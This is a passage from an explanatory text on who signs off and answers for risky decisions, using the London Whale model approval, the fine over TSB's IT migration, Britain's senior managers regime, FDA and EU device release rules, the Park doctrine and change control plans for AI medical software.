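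It also expects each bank to give an identified senior manager overall responsibility for that approach. A separate regime already makes this manager personally answerable to the regulators. The manager has to make sure that the bank has independent validation and effective challenge, has enough staff for both, and acts promptly on the findings. If Marrable were British and Lindqvist's team had three validators for 600 models, the PRA would know which manager to ask about the staffing.

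The manager is responsible for the system, not for every model that goes through it. The PRA says the appointment does not relieve business and risk staff of their responsibilities for individual models. Marrable would still need Oduya's signature to show who approved this model for use. SS1/23 also covers models with qualitative output and does not exclude generative AI, so a British bank would find it harder to argue that its letter-reading language model fell outside the principles.

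### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a formal approval process and a central group of model reviewers in January 2012, nine months after US supervisors issued SR 11-7. The reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio, and the portfolio later lost at least $6.2 billion.

The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. Its London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. One of them was Bruno Iksil, whom rivals nicknamed the London Whale. The bank limited the traders' risk partly by capping the portfolio's *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of the most it should lose on a normal day. JPMorgan used a 95% threshold, so a VaR of $100 million meant the bank expected to lose more than that on only five trading days in a hundred.

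*JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019) recounts that in January the portfolio put the investment office over its VaR limit for four days in a row. It also put the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. In March 2013, a Senate subcommittee that had investigated the losses published internal emails showing that the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The emails also show that senior executives were told that a new model was on its way and would cut the investment office's VaR by 44%. The people waiting for the reviewers' decision therefore knew that approving the model would solve their problem with the limits.

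The bank's own task force wrote in its January 2013 report that the model's developer worked in the investment office and answered to the trader who had asked for the model. He had never built a VaR model before, and he did not get all the help he requested. New capital rules were coming, which was a legitimate reason for the work, but the developer, the trader and the office's risk staff also believed that the existing model exaggerated the risk.

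The reviewers, who worked outside the investment office, found that staff had to copy data by hand from one spreadsheet to another and considered this error-prone. They approved the model anyway, after limited testing against past results, with an action plan for the office to automate the calculation. The office had pressed them for a quick decision because of the breached limit. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried in response, and thought this might have made them more willing to overlook the flaws. Lesley Daniels Webster, a head of risk management at the bank until 2005, told Treasury & Risk's *Iksil took big risks for years* (2012) that banks usually run a new model alongside the old one for about three months before relying on it.

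The investment office switched to the new model on 30 January. Its VaR fell at once from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach. Nobody finished the automation. By the end of March the traders had increased the portfolio's net size from $51 billion to $157 billion.

Part of the fall in VaR came from a mistake in arithmetic. To measure how much a rate had moved, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

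intended: (*new* − *old*) ÷ ((*new* + *old*) ÷ 2)

actual: (*new* − *old*) ÷ (*new* + *old*)

If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the first formula gives 9.5% and the second gives 4.8%. The second result is always half the first, so the spreadsheet understated market volatility by half wherever it used the second formula. The task force could not determine how much this lowered the total, because the error may not have affected every contract and the new model was designed to produce lower figures anyway.

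According to *CIO Task Force Update*, slides the bank presented that July, staff found the errors in early May and the bank went back to the old model. On 10 May it corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. That day, Dimon attributed the reversal to "constant changes and updates to models". A former risk manager at the bank told Treasury & Risk that such updates normally happened no more than once a year.

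By the standards of SR 11-7, the reviewers seem to have had enough competence to notice the spreadsheets and enough formal authority to refuse approval. But they had no way to enforce their condition once the model was in use. If the approval had lapsed when the automation was not delivered, the bank would have returned to the old model and its higher figure well before May. The investment office's own risk staff were in an even weaker position. The bank admitted in its July slides that they did not challenge the traders forcefully, and the task force found that some of them did not feel independent enough to do so. The office's chief risk officer was new and still learning the job while the traders built up the positions.

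A correct VaR might not have stopped the trading. Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and executives had already raised the VaR limit once when it constrained the trading. But with an accurate figure, they would have had to either cut the positions or keep approving higher limits under their own names, knowing the true size of the risk.

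The approval papers and emails proved more useful afterwards. Because the reviewers had written down both their concern about the spreadsheets and the promise to automate, investigators could establish that the bank had known of the weakness, had accepted it on a condition and had not enforced that condition. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, reports that the bank replaced the senior managers responsible for the losses, took back as much pay as it could from those most closely involved, and halved Dimon's pay for the year from $23 million to $11.5 million. These measures concerned the losses as a whole, and the filing mentions no penalty for approving the model. It does report that the board accepted a committee's recommendation to give directors responsible for risk more systematic reports on model approval and on how the bank responded when traders exceeded significant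 limits.

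## Making named senior managers answer for decisions in finance

JPMorgan itself decided which of its managers would lose pay over the London Whale losses. In Britain, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a bank must tell the regulator in advance what each senior manager is responsible for, and the regulator can fine those managers directly. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most regulated financial firms by 2021, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) enforces it alongside the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat their customers.

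### How the regime works

Before appointing a chief executive, a head of risk or another senior manager, a bank must check that the person is fit for the job and then ask the regulators to approve the appointment. The application includes a *statement of responsibilities*, which lists what the person will answer for. The bank also keeps a *responsibilities map*, which shows how the managers' duties fit together and who reports to whom. Some duties must always go to a senior manager. According to the Bank of England, one of these is making sure that the bank follows the PRA's rules on outsourcing.

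A map like this might have shown the hospital group in the triage case that nobody was responsible for releasing the tool. When a senior manager leaves, the bank must also take reasonable steps to give the successor the information they need. This usually includes a handover note about unfinished work and known risks, so the successor cannot easily claim not to have been told about them.

If a bank breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the senior manager responsible for the part of the business where it happened, but they must show that the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect of someone in that position to prevent the breach. A manager who took those steps is not liable, however serious the breach. Separate conduct rules require senior managers to take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business within the regulations. The regulators can fine managers,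 censure them publicly, suspend them or ban them from the industry. Senior managers also commit a criminal offence if they knowingly take a risk that causes a bank to fail and their conduct falls far below what one could reasonably expect.

The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff whose work could cause significant harm. Their employer, not the regulator, certifies each year that they are fit for the job.

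None of these documents is an approval record. A statement of responsibilities can show that a chief information officer is responsible for new computer systems, but not whether she approved a particular system or what evidence she based the approval on.

### The presumption of guilt

The original law was harsher. Suppose a bank overcharges 40,000 borrowers, and two years later nobody can find the emails or minutes showing what the head of lending did about the first complaints. Under the law that Parliament passed in 2013, she would have been guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps. Under the present law, the regulator has to prove that she did not. If the bank had kept good records, both rules would usually produce the same result. Without them, she loses under the first rule and the regulator loses under the second. ("Guilty" here meant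 open to a regulator's penalties, not to a criminal conviction.)

The idea came from the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which investigated British banks after the financial crisis and reported in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The case for the presumption was that a manager knows what she did and controls much of the evidence, while a regulator has to reconstruct what happened years later.

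Opponents warned that presuming guilt from a job title was unjust and might breach the right to a fair trial. They also expected good candidates to turn down senior posts. In October 2015 the Treasury announced plans to extend the regime to all financial firms, and argued that the presumption would be disproportionate for so many businesses. Parliament replaced the presumption in 2016, before it had taken full effect. The government insisted that senior managers' obligations were as tough as before, while critics accused it of giving in to the banks. The change affected only the burden of proof, but that burden matters most when records are poor, and a regulator now has to build its case largely from documents that the bank chose to keep.

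### TSB's move to a new computer system

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but continued to run on Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's system by the end of 2017. Sabadell's IT subsidiaries, SABIS, would build and run the new system. Once the move was complete, TSB would have almost no way to return to the old one.

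Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, ran SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB in October 2015. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca lists among his responsibilities designing and managing the migration and managing TSB's relationship with SABIS. TSB's risk register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make the bank's services unstable.

TSB missed its first target date, in November 2017. It publicly announced a new target of early 2018 almost a month before its board approved a plan for meeting it, and the work soon fell behind that plan too. To keep to the date, staff ran tests in parallel instead of one after another as planned, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB. They finished testing only the day before the board's decision. Both regulators accept that TSB always intended to wait until it was ready.

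The approvals left a clear record, which the PRA's *Final Notice* (2022) to TSB sets out. On 10 April 2018 the board agreed to notify Lloyds that TSB was leaving, which ended the option of running on a copy of Lloyds's system. On 18 April the board considered a 972-page memo recommending the move and set up a sub-committee to authorise it, which the sub-committee did the next day. A team of executives started the migration on 20 April, and on 22 April the sub-committee authorised them to complete it.

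The memo contained an attestation from each executive that their department was ready, with a note of the residual risks. It also included opinions from TSB's risk and audit staff. To prepare the attestations, departments had answered a grid of questions and stored the supporting evidence online. TSB (2019) also cites nine successful dress rehearsals and a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. The attestations were identical except for Abarca's, which had an extra paragraph saying that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready and that he was "satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

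The migration transferred the data correctly, but many customers could not use internet or mobile banking. When they phoned or went to a branch instead, they overwhelmed those services as well. TSB received 225,492 complaints over the following year and paid £32.7 million in redress. TSB did not return to normal until 10 December.

One cause was a decision that the 972 pages did not record. TSB had two data centres, meant to run side by side so that either could keep the bank going if the other failed. The original plan was to test them running together under heavy use, but around the end of February TSB accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. The PRA found that staff made this decision informally and did not document it or report it to anyone above them, because they did not see it as a risk. The FCA thinks the full test would probably have found a fault that kept customers out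 of internet and mobile banking.

### Why the regulator fined the chief information officer

In December 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. Four months later the PRA fined Abarca. Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* (2023) describes this as the PRA's first action against a senior manager for breaching the Senior Manager Conduct Rules.

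The PRA fined Abarca because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB supervised SABIS properly, and in particular because he had relied too heavily on one letter. It did not fine him for the timetable or for the decision to test one data centre, although it attributed that decision to TSB's IT function, which he led.

SABIS sent Abarca that letter on 5 April. Only the day before, it had asked its four critical suppliers to confirm that they were ready, and three had replied. All but one of the confirmations had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. SABIS had not finished all its own tests either, but wrote that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. TSB did not receive the suppliers' confirmations directly at the time, and the letter from SABIS was in the online evidence store but not in the board's papers. The directors were therefore relying on Abarca's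 account of what SABIS had told him about its suppliers' expectations.

The PRA's findings suggest what he should have asked before signing:

| What Abarca had | What the PRA found missing | A question for SABIS |
|---|---|---|
| A letter predicting that SABIS would be ready | Facts about which work was complete | Which tests have you finished, on what equipment, and with what results? |
| SABIS's word that critical suppliers were confident | Any check on whether SABIS had examined their claims | Can I read their letters, and how did you verify them? |
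| Twelve days between the letter and his attestation | An updated confirmation | Which of the caveats still apply today? |
| Months of problems with services already on the new system, such as cash machines and mobile banking | A formal reassessment of SABIS | Why did these go wrong, and what has changed before you take on the whole bank? |

Asking might not have prevented the failure, because SABIS could have sent a more confident letter. But Abarca would have learned from a precise answer to the first question that nobody had tested the two data centres together.

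Abarca earned about £777,000 in the year before the migration, and the PRA set his fine at 15% of that, or £116,600. A 30% discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620. The PRA made no finding that he had been dishonest or reckless.

TSB's board commissioned an independent review from the law firm Slaughter and May and published it in November 2019. *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) reports that the reviewers called the IT chief's assessment of readiness "ill-judged". According to QA Financial, they also found that the board had asked some pertinent questions but had missed certain "common sense challenges", and that it knew of about 800 defects when the system went live with more than 2,000.

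The board rejected parts of the review, saying the evidence it saw had indicated readiness. Paul Pester, the chief executive who lost his job over the failure, complained of the reviewers' "scattergun approach", according to City A.M.'s *TSB IT meltdown*. Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes a member of the board at the time as saying that, if the findings were right, the decision to test one data centre "was kept from me".

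This is a fair defence on the data centres, since directors can hardly question a decision they have never heard of. It is weaker on the timetable, because the board knew that the first plan had failed. The FCA found that nobody had sufficiently discussed with the directors why it had failed or whether the second plan was realistic. In *Boardroom Essential* (2025), Slaughter and May warns more generally that staff tend to soften bad news as they pass it upwards, for example by changing a red flag to amber, so that the board learns the truth only after a disaster.

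### Does the regime punish the right people?

The regulators have rarely punished senior managers publicly under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. They fined Abarca in 2023, seven years after the regime began and five years after TSB's migration. In 2025 a tribunal upheld the FCA's decision to ban Staley from senior posts for approving a letter, drafted by others, that gave the regulator a misleading account of his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

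There may be so few cases because managers fear punishment and behave well, because cases are slow and hard to prove, or because the regulators prefer to settle matters in private. The number of fines does not show which explanation is right.

Critics object that such a regime punishes whoever is easiest to identify. Abarca did not choose Sabadell's original timetable, and the board decided to migrate, but he had signed a paragraph that nobody else signed. Whoever agreed to test a single data centre left no signature, so that decision was much harder to attribute to anyone. A regulator that relies on signatures may well penalise people who document their decisions before people who do not.

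However, the PRA fined Abarca for his own part in the failure, under a duty he had accepted in writing two years earlier, and it fined the bank far more. He was not made a scapegoat for the whole failure. The objection would be stronger if his employer had given him the duty without the power to carry it out, but the PRA's notice describes him as instrumental in postponing the first migration date, which suggests he had that power.

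The other common objection, which opponents raised in 2015, is that personal liability drives good candidates away. This is plausible for a job like Abarca's, in which a manager depends on 85 subcontractors he did not choose. But the risk of a fine has so far been low, and the test protects managers who can show they took sensible precautions. Surveys of serving managers provide limited evidence on this objection because they leave out anyone who declined the job.

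### Australia and Ireland

Other countries have copied the British approach, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Australia's Financial Accountability Regime replaced a narrower scheme for banks in March 2024 and expanded to cover insurers and pension funds a year later. Firms register their accountable managers with the regulators, who, unlike British regulators, do not vet each one for fitness. The managers must take reasonable steps to prevent certain breaches, but Australia's parliament decided against direct fines for those who fail to. Instead, firms must generally hold back part of a manager's bonus for at least four years and reduce it if the manager breaks the rules. The regulators can also disqualify people.

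Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime is closer to the British model. It began in July 2024 with banks, insurers and some investment firms. It requires statements of responsibilities and a responsibilities map, and senior executives must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches by the firm. The legislation behind it made it easier for Ireland's central bank to pursue individuals, because the bank no longer always has to show that the person took part in the firm's breach.

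### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Britain is loosening its own regime. In July 2025 the government and the regulators set out to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. The regulators made a first set of rule changes in April 2026. The government announced its decisions the same month in *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), and a bill to carry them out entered Parliament in May.

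In October the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people. Firms would notify the regulators of appointments to some senior posts instead of asking for approval. EconoTimes reports that the FCA expects the proposals to save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. The consultation closes on 22 January 2027, and the changes could take effect in the second half of that year.

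Firms that replied to the government complained mainly about paperwork and delay. Many regarded the annual certificate as a formality that gave them no new information. A minority worried that firms would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from headquarters. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* raise a similar concern, and the FCA accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm.

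Managers appointed by notification would still have to follow the conduct rules and take reasonable steps, so the reforms mostly weaken checks made before an appointment. The bill would also remove the detailed legal requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own. Removing those requirements could matter more than losing the approvals. The PRA had approved Abarca's type of role, which did nothing to improve the migration, but his written responsibilities were central to the case against him. A vaguer statement would have given him more room to argue that supervising SABIS was someone else's job.

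### Who answers for AI

Suppose a British bank buys a language model to advise customers on mortgages, and the model recommends unaffordable loans to thousands of them. The senior managers regime has no separate role for AI, so the regulators would expect the manager who runs mortgages or the one who runs technology to answer for it. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* reports that the FCA considers its existing rules flexible enough to cover such cases.

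Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published in January, that the regulators and the Treasury were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of 2026 on senior managers' accountability for harm caused through AI, and on how much assurance managers should obtain before using it.

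In the TSB case, the PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities", so a developer's letter saying the model is safe would not be enough. But Abarca could have demanded test results from a company in the same group as his bank, whereas a manager buying a model from a large AI developer may have no right to see how it was trained and may not be able to predict how it will answer a question nobody has tried. The manager could test the model on several thousand realistic mortgage enquiries, limit it to simple cases, or decide not to use it. Without guidance, she would find out which of these counted as reasonable only after something had gone wrong.

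## Signing off the release of medical devices and their software

Makers of medical devices have much clearer instructions than that bank manager. The law specifies which checks they must finish before a release and which documents someone must approve. In the United States, many of these requirements now come from ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers' quality systems. A revised Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule made the standard part of US law on 2 February 2026.

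### One diagnostic device from design to release

Suppose a company called Kestrel develops PleuraFlag, software that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every image, so the main danger is delay. If the software misses a collapsed lung, other patients' images move ahead of that patient's, and the patient may wait longer than they would have without the software.

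US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. The *Quality Management System Regulation* (eCFR, 2024) applies ISO 13485's design requirements to every device in the two higher classes and to software-automated devices in the lowest class, so PleuraFlag must meet them. Kestrel must plan who has authority over each design stage, but it can choose the job titles.

Ines Moreau, the head of development, signs the requirements that PleuraFlag find at least 90% of collapsed lungs and flag them within three minutes. At a design review, Amara Bello, a radiologist, asks why no training images came from the portable machines that staff wheel to patients too ill to move. Kestrel records her question and who attended.

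*Verification* then checks the product against its written requirements. Tomasz Wilk, a test engineer, runs PleuraFlag on 2,000 stored X-rays, 400 of which show a collapsed lung. It finds 376 of those 400, or 94%, and passes.

*Validation* checks whether the product works for its intended users and patients. Bello tests PleuraFlag in three hospitals. It detects 184 of 200 collapsed lungs (92%) on images from fixed machines, but only 41 of 50 (82%) on images from portable machines, so Kestrel restricts the intended use to fixed machines.

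Henrik Dahl, the chief medical officer, compares the remaining risk with limits that Kestrel's management set before the tests. He accepts that PleuraFlag may miss about 8 in 100 collapsed lungs, because the patients it does flag will get help sooner. Finally, Joan Petrie, the head of quality, signs the release after confirming that the file is complete, that the FDA has cleared the device for sale, and that the software being released is the version Kestrel tested.

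| Step | Who signs at Kestrel | What ISO 13485 requires on record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Moreau | Approval |
| Design review | Everyone who attended | Results, participants and date |
| Verification | Wilk | Results and conclusions |
| Validation | Bello | Results and conclusions, before customers use the product |
| Risk acceptance | Dahl | Records of risk management; a companion standard, ISO 14971, requires a review before release by people with suitable authority |
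| Release | Petrie | The identity of the person who authorised it |

Kestrel collects more signatures than the standard expressly requires. The FDA originally proposed that companies obtain a signature from each person who approved a record, but manufacturers complained that this seemed to cover every record they kept. The agency dropped the proposal in the final rule, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). It explained that where ISO 13485 uses the word "approved", the document needs a signature and a date, which may be electronic. Moreau therefore has to sign the requirements, while the standard requires only a record of Wilk's results.

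The new rule also weakened one protection. The old rule required every design review to include somebody without direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires people from the functions concerned and "other specialist personnel", and the FDA acknowledged that the explicit requirement for an independent reviewer had gone. It argued that companies need flexibility and that a successful quality system will still work in much the same way. But Moreau could now comply with a review by her own team and a specialist who had helped with the design, and Bello might not have been there to ask about portable machines. US bank supervisors made their guidance on models unenforceable two months later, but they kept the principle of independent challenge.

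The rule also became stricter in one respect. Inspectors can now demand a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which they could not do before. The questions and answers in FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* confirm that this includes documents from before February 2026. If an auditor at Kestrel had written in 2025 that Petrie signed releases before the tests were finished, an inspector could read that report. Several commenters feared that this access would make such reports less complete or less useful. The FDA replied that regulators elsewhere could already read them.

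### Three ways to choose the signer

Kestrel chose its own signers. European law and England's National Health Service (NHS) limit companies' freedom to do this in three ways.

The strictest sign-off rule applies to medicines. A badly made batch of a good medicine can be dangerous, so EU law requires a *Qualified Person* to certify each batch before it goes on sale. This is usually a pharmacist, chemist or biologist with practical experience in the industry. The Qualified Person records in a register that the company made and checked the batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. If a factory presses 300,000 tablets at the wrong strength, the Qualified Person refuses to certify them and the company may not sell them. The Qualified Person does not decide whether the medicine itself is safe enough to sell, because a regulator has already decided that.

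Article 15 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, requires device manufacturers to have a *person responsible for regulatory compliance*. According to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, one way to qualify is a degree in a field such as law, medicine or engineering plus a year's experience in regulatory affairs or quality management. This person must make sure that the company checks its devices properly before release, keeps its technical documents up to date, and monitors and reports problems afterwards. The company can divide these duties among several people if it records each person's duties in writing. BSI's *Responsible persons* explains that the company must give the authorities their names and contact details when it registers.

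Article 15 does not require this person to sign each release or expressly empower them to stop one, but it does offer them some protection. BSI's *Have you identified your person responsible for regulatory compliance?* notes that people in this role should not suffer financially or professionally for doing it properly, even if they are outside contractors, whom small companies may use. If Kestrel sold PleuraFlag in Europe and gave Petrie the role, it could not lawfully demote her for objecting to the inclusion of portable machines. It might still overrule her, whereas a drug company cannot sell a batch over its Qualified Person's objection.

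In England, two NHS standards cover the clinical risks of health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products. Each requires the organisation it covers to appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered health professional trained in risk management. The manufacturer lists the hazards, explains in a safety case report why the product is acceptably safe, and gives the report to the hospital. The hospital's own officer then considers the risks of using the product there. If the hospital group with the triage tool had followed DCB0160, the physician who worried about patients over eighty could have taken the objection to the group's clinical safety officer, whose job was to deal with it.

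Makers of medical device software for the NHS have to follow both DCB0129 and ISO 14971. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that ISO 14971 also covers risks to users and the environment, while DCB0129 covers only risks to patients and requires the safety officer. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* describes an assurance process in which a central group reviews a supplier's safety documents and issues a "Clinical Authority to Release". This adds an approver who does not work for the supplier.

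The current versions of the standards, 4.2 of DCB0129 and 3.2 of DCB0160, date from 2018 and are older than most of the AI products now in hospitals. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says that they do not adequately address AI and that health bodies only have to "have regard to" them. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, so future versions could impose a duty to comply, including on software suppliers. All eleven focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and participants thought the existing checks on compliance were too weak. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and NHS England plans to publish a response with its approach to revising the standards.

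A smaller dispute concerns who counts as a suitable clinician. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), written by a practitioner, reports that NHS England has accepted officers registered abroad, and doubts that someone unfamiliar with how the NHS works can judge safety there. The doubt seems fair for a hospital's officer, who has to know how busy the wards are at night, but it is weaker for a manufacturer's officer, who mainly needs to understand the product and the illness.

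### Convicting executives who did not know

A person can be answerable for a device without having signed for it. In the United States, a court can convict an executive over an unlawful food, drug or device even if the executive did not know about the violation. Lawyers call this the *responsible corporate officer doctrine*, or the Park doctrine, after the Supreme Court case *United States v. Park* (1975).

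John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 inspectors found rodent droppings in its Baltimore warehouse, and when they returned in March 1972 some of the food was still contaminated. Park testified that he had asked the company's head of legal affairs about Baltimore, heard that the local vice president was dealing with it, and did not think he could have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each. An appeals court reversed the conviction because the jury had not been told to look for any wrongful action by Park himself, but the Supreme Court restored it, six to three.

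The majority held that prosecutors must prove that an executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. They do not have to show that he took part in the violation or knew about it, but his job title alone is not enough. An executive may also argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he offers some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. This defence is narrower than the "reasonable steps" test for British bankers, because the Court demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" and excused only what was objectively impossible.

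The letter about Philadelphia badly damaged Park's defence that he had relied on dependable subordinates. It showed that he had known since 1970 that his arrangements might not work, because largely the same people were in charge of sanitation at both warehouses. At a device company, a written objection in an approval record could similarly undermine an executive's later claim to have trusted the team.

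In his dissent, Justice Potter Stewart accepted that a careless executive could be guilty. He objected that the trial judge had told the jury to convict if Park had a "responsible relation" to the situation, without explaining what that meant. He thought this amounted to telling the jurors to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty.

### The Synthes bone cement case

Courts have rarely sent executives to prison under this doctrine. The best-known exception among device makers is Synthes, whose subsidiary Norian made a cement for filling broken bones. The FDA had cleared the cement, Norian XR, with a label warning against its use for a type of spinal fracture common in elderly people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Executives of International Medical Device Maker Sentenced to Prison* (2011), the company promoted it for those fractures and ran what amounted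 to clinical trials without the FDA's permission. Its own pilot studies had shown that the cement could clot human blood in a test tube and that such clots lodged in a pig's lungs.

Three patients died on the operating table, although MassDevice notes that nobody established that the cement killed them. The company stopped marketing the cement after the third death, in January 2004, but did not recall it. A recall would have meant telling the FDA about the deaths. The company then made false statements to FDA inspectors.

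Four executives each pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, an offence that does not require proof of knowledge or intent. Michael Huggins, a former president of Synthes North America, and Thomas Higgins, who had run the spine division, received nine months in prison. John Walsh, who was in charge of regulatory affairs, received five months. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fourth ex-Synthes executive sentenced in illegal use of bone cements* (2011) reports that three weeks later the judge gave Walsh's supervisor, Richard Bohner, eight months. Each of the four also had to pay $100,000.

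Holland & Knight (2011), a law firm, wrote that the men had pleaded guilty "merely as responsible corporate officers", but the judge told Bohner that it was not a traditional Park case, "because the decision-makers are here". Both descriptions can be accurate, since the doctrine made the convictions easier to obtain, while the judge gave the executives' active part in the scheme as his reason for the prison terms. The case is therefore poor evidence that American courts will imprison a manager who knew nothing of the wrongdoing.

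It also left unclear who had made the decision. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Three former Synthes officials sentenced to prison* (2011) reports that Bohner's lawyer blamed the chairman of the board, whom prosecutors had not charged, as the "ultimate authority" behind the trial. A signed approval might have settled the matter, but people who know a trial is illegal have good reason not to approve it in writing.

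Prosecutors had an easier task with Charlie Chi, the chief executive of OtisMed, who pleaded guilty in December 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Otismed CEO Sentenced To Two Years In Prison* describes how he intentionally distributed a knee surgery device after the FDA had rejected the company's application to market it. The rejection was already on record, and he had no authorisation to cite in his defence.

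### Approving future changes in advance

One update to a medical device's AI software can change every copy in use, whereas makers can usually improve a hip implant without replacing those already in patients. If an update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker normally needs a new authorisation from the FDA. A company that retrains its model every three months could therefore spend much of its time waiting for authorisation. In December 2022, Congress responded by confirming that the FDA may approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

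The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), gives examples for six hypothetical devices. It advises companies to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

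Kestrel's plan for PleuraFlag allows two kinds of change. The company may retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the new version finds no less than 90% of collapsed lungs, two percentage points below the original. It may also add new models of fixed X-ray machine if PleuraFlag performs as well on them. Each test must use 1,000 new images, and two radiologists must decide independently which ones show a collapsed lung. During the next year Kestrel considers seven updates:

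| Update | New FDA authorisation? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model has fewer false alarms and finds 91% of collapsed lungs | No | The plan includes it, and it passed |
| PleuraFlag works equally well on a new fixed machine | No | The plan includes it, and it passed |
| Retrained model finds only 88% | Very likely, if Kestrel still wants to release it | It failed the plan's test |
| Retrained model finds 93%, but only one radiologist checked the images | Very likely | Kestrel did not follow the agreed method |
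| PleuraFlag accepts images from portable machines | Yes | The intended use excludes them |
| PleuraFlag also finds misplaced feeding tubes | Yes | This is a new function |
| Kestrel corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | No | It does not affect safety or effectiveness |

Petrie still has to sign every update that Kestrel releases, including the first two. The plan removes the need for another decision by the regulator, but the company must review, approve and document each design change under its own quality system. This might take a minute for the spelling mistake, but for the retrained model she would have to check that the change was in the plan and that Wilk had tested it as agreed. Petrie cannot approve the fourth update under the plan, even though the model seems better than the original, because one radiologist may have missed cases that a second would have caught.

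If Kestrel released that version anyway, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and shipping such a device is a prohibited act. An executive with the power to prevent the release could then face prosecution under the Park doctrine. Kestrel would generally need a new application to change the plan itself, for example to permit one radiologist instead of two.

Kestrel ties the 90% limit to the original version because small losses can add up, as they could with Tarn-4. If each update were allowed to lose one percentage point relative to the previous one, ten updates could lower PleuraFlag's detection rate from 92% to 82%. The FDA also uses a fixed comparison in one of its examples, a monitor that warns staff when an intensive care patient becomes unstable.

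The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates itself, possibly differently at each hospital. It suggests that makers set clear boundaries for such updates. A manager could approve those boundaries beforehand but might never see a particular version before it began sorting patients' X-rays. She would be in a similar position to someone who signs a mandate for an AI agent.

### What carries over to a general-purpose model

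Kestrel could validate PleuraFlag because it knew what the software was for. It could find the right patients, count the collapsed lungs and discover that the software was weaker with portable machines. Tarnside can verify that Tarn-4 refuses most requests for hacking instructions, but it cannot validate the model for everything that 400 companies might do with it. One customer may draft invoices with it and another may summarise medical records, and no single test can show that it is good enough for both.

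A further problem is that models can acquire abilities nobody planned. In the FDA's example of the patient monitor, the manufacturer retrains its model and finds that the new version can predict instability before it begins. Because this ability was unplanned, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation before advertising it. When a general-purpose model acquires an unplanned ability, users can discover and exploit it whether or not the developer advertises it, so the intended use is a poor test of when Tarn-4 needs a new signature.

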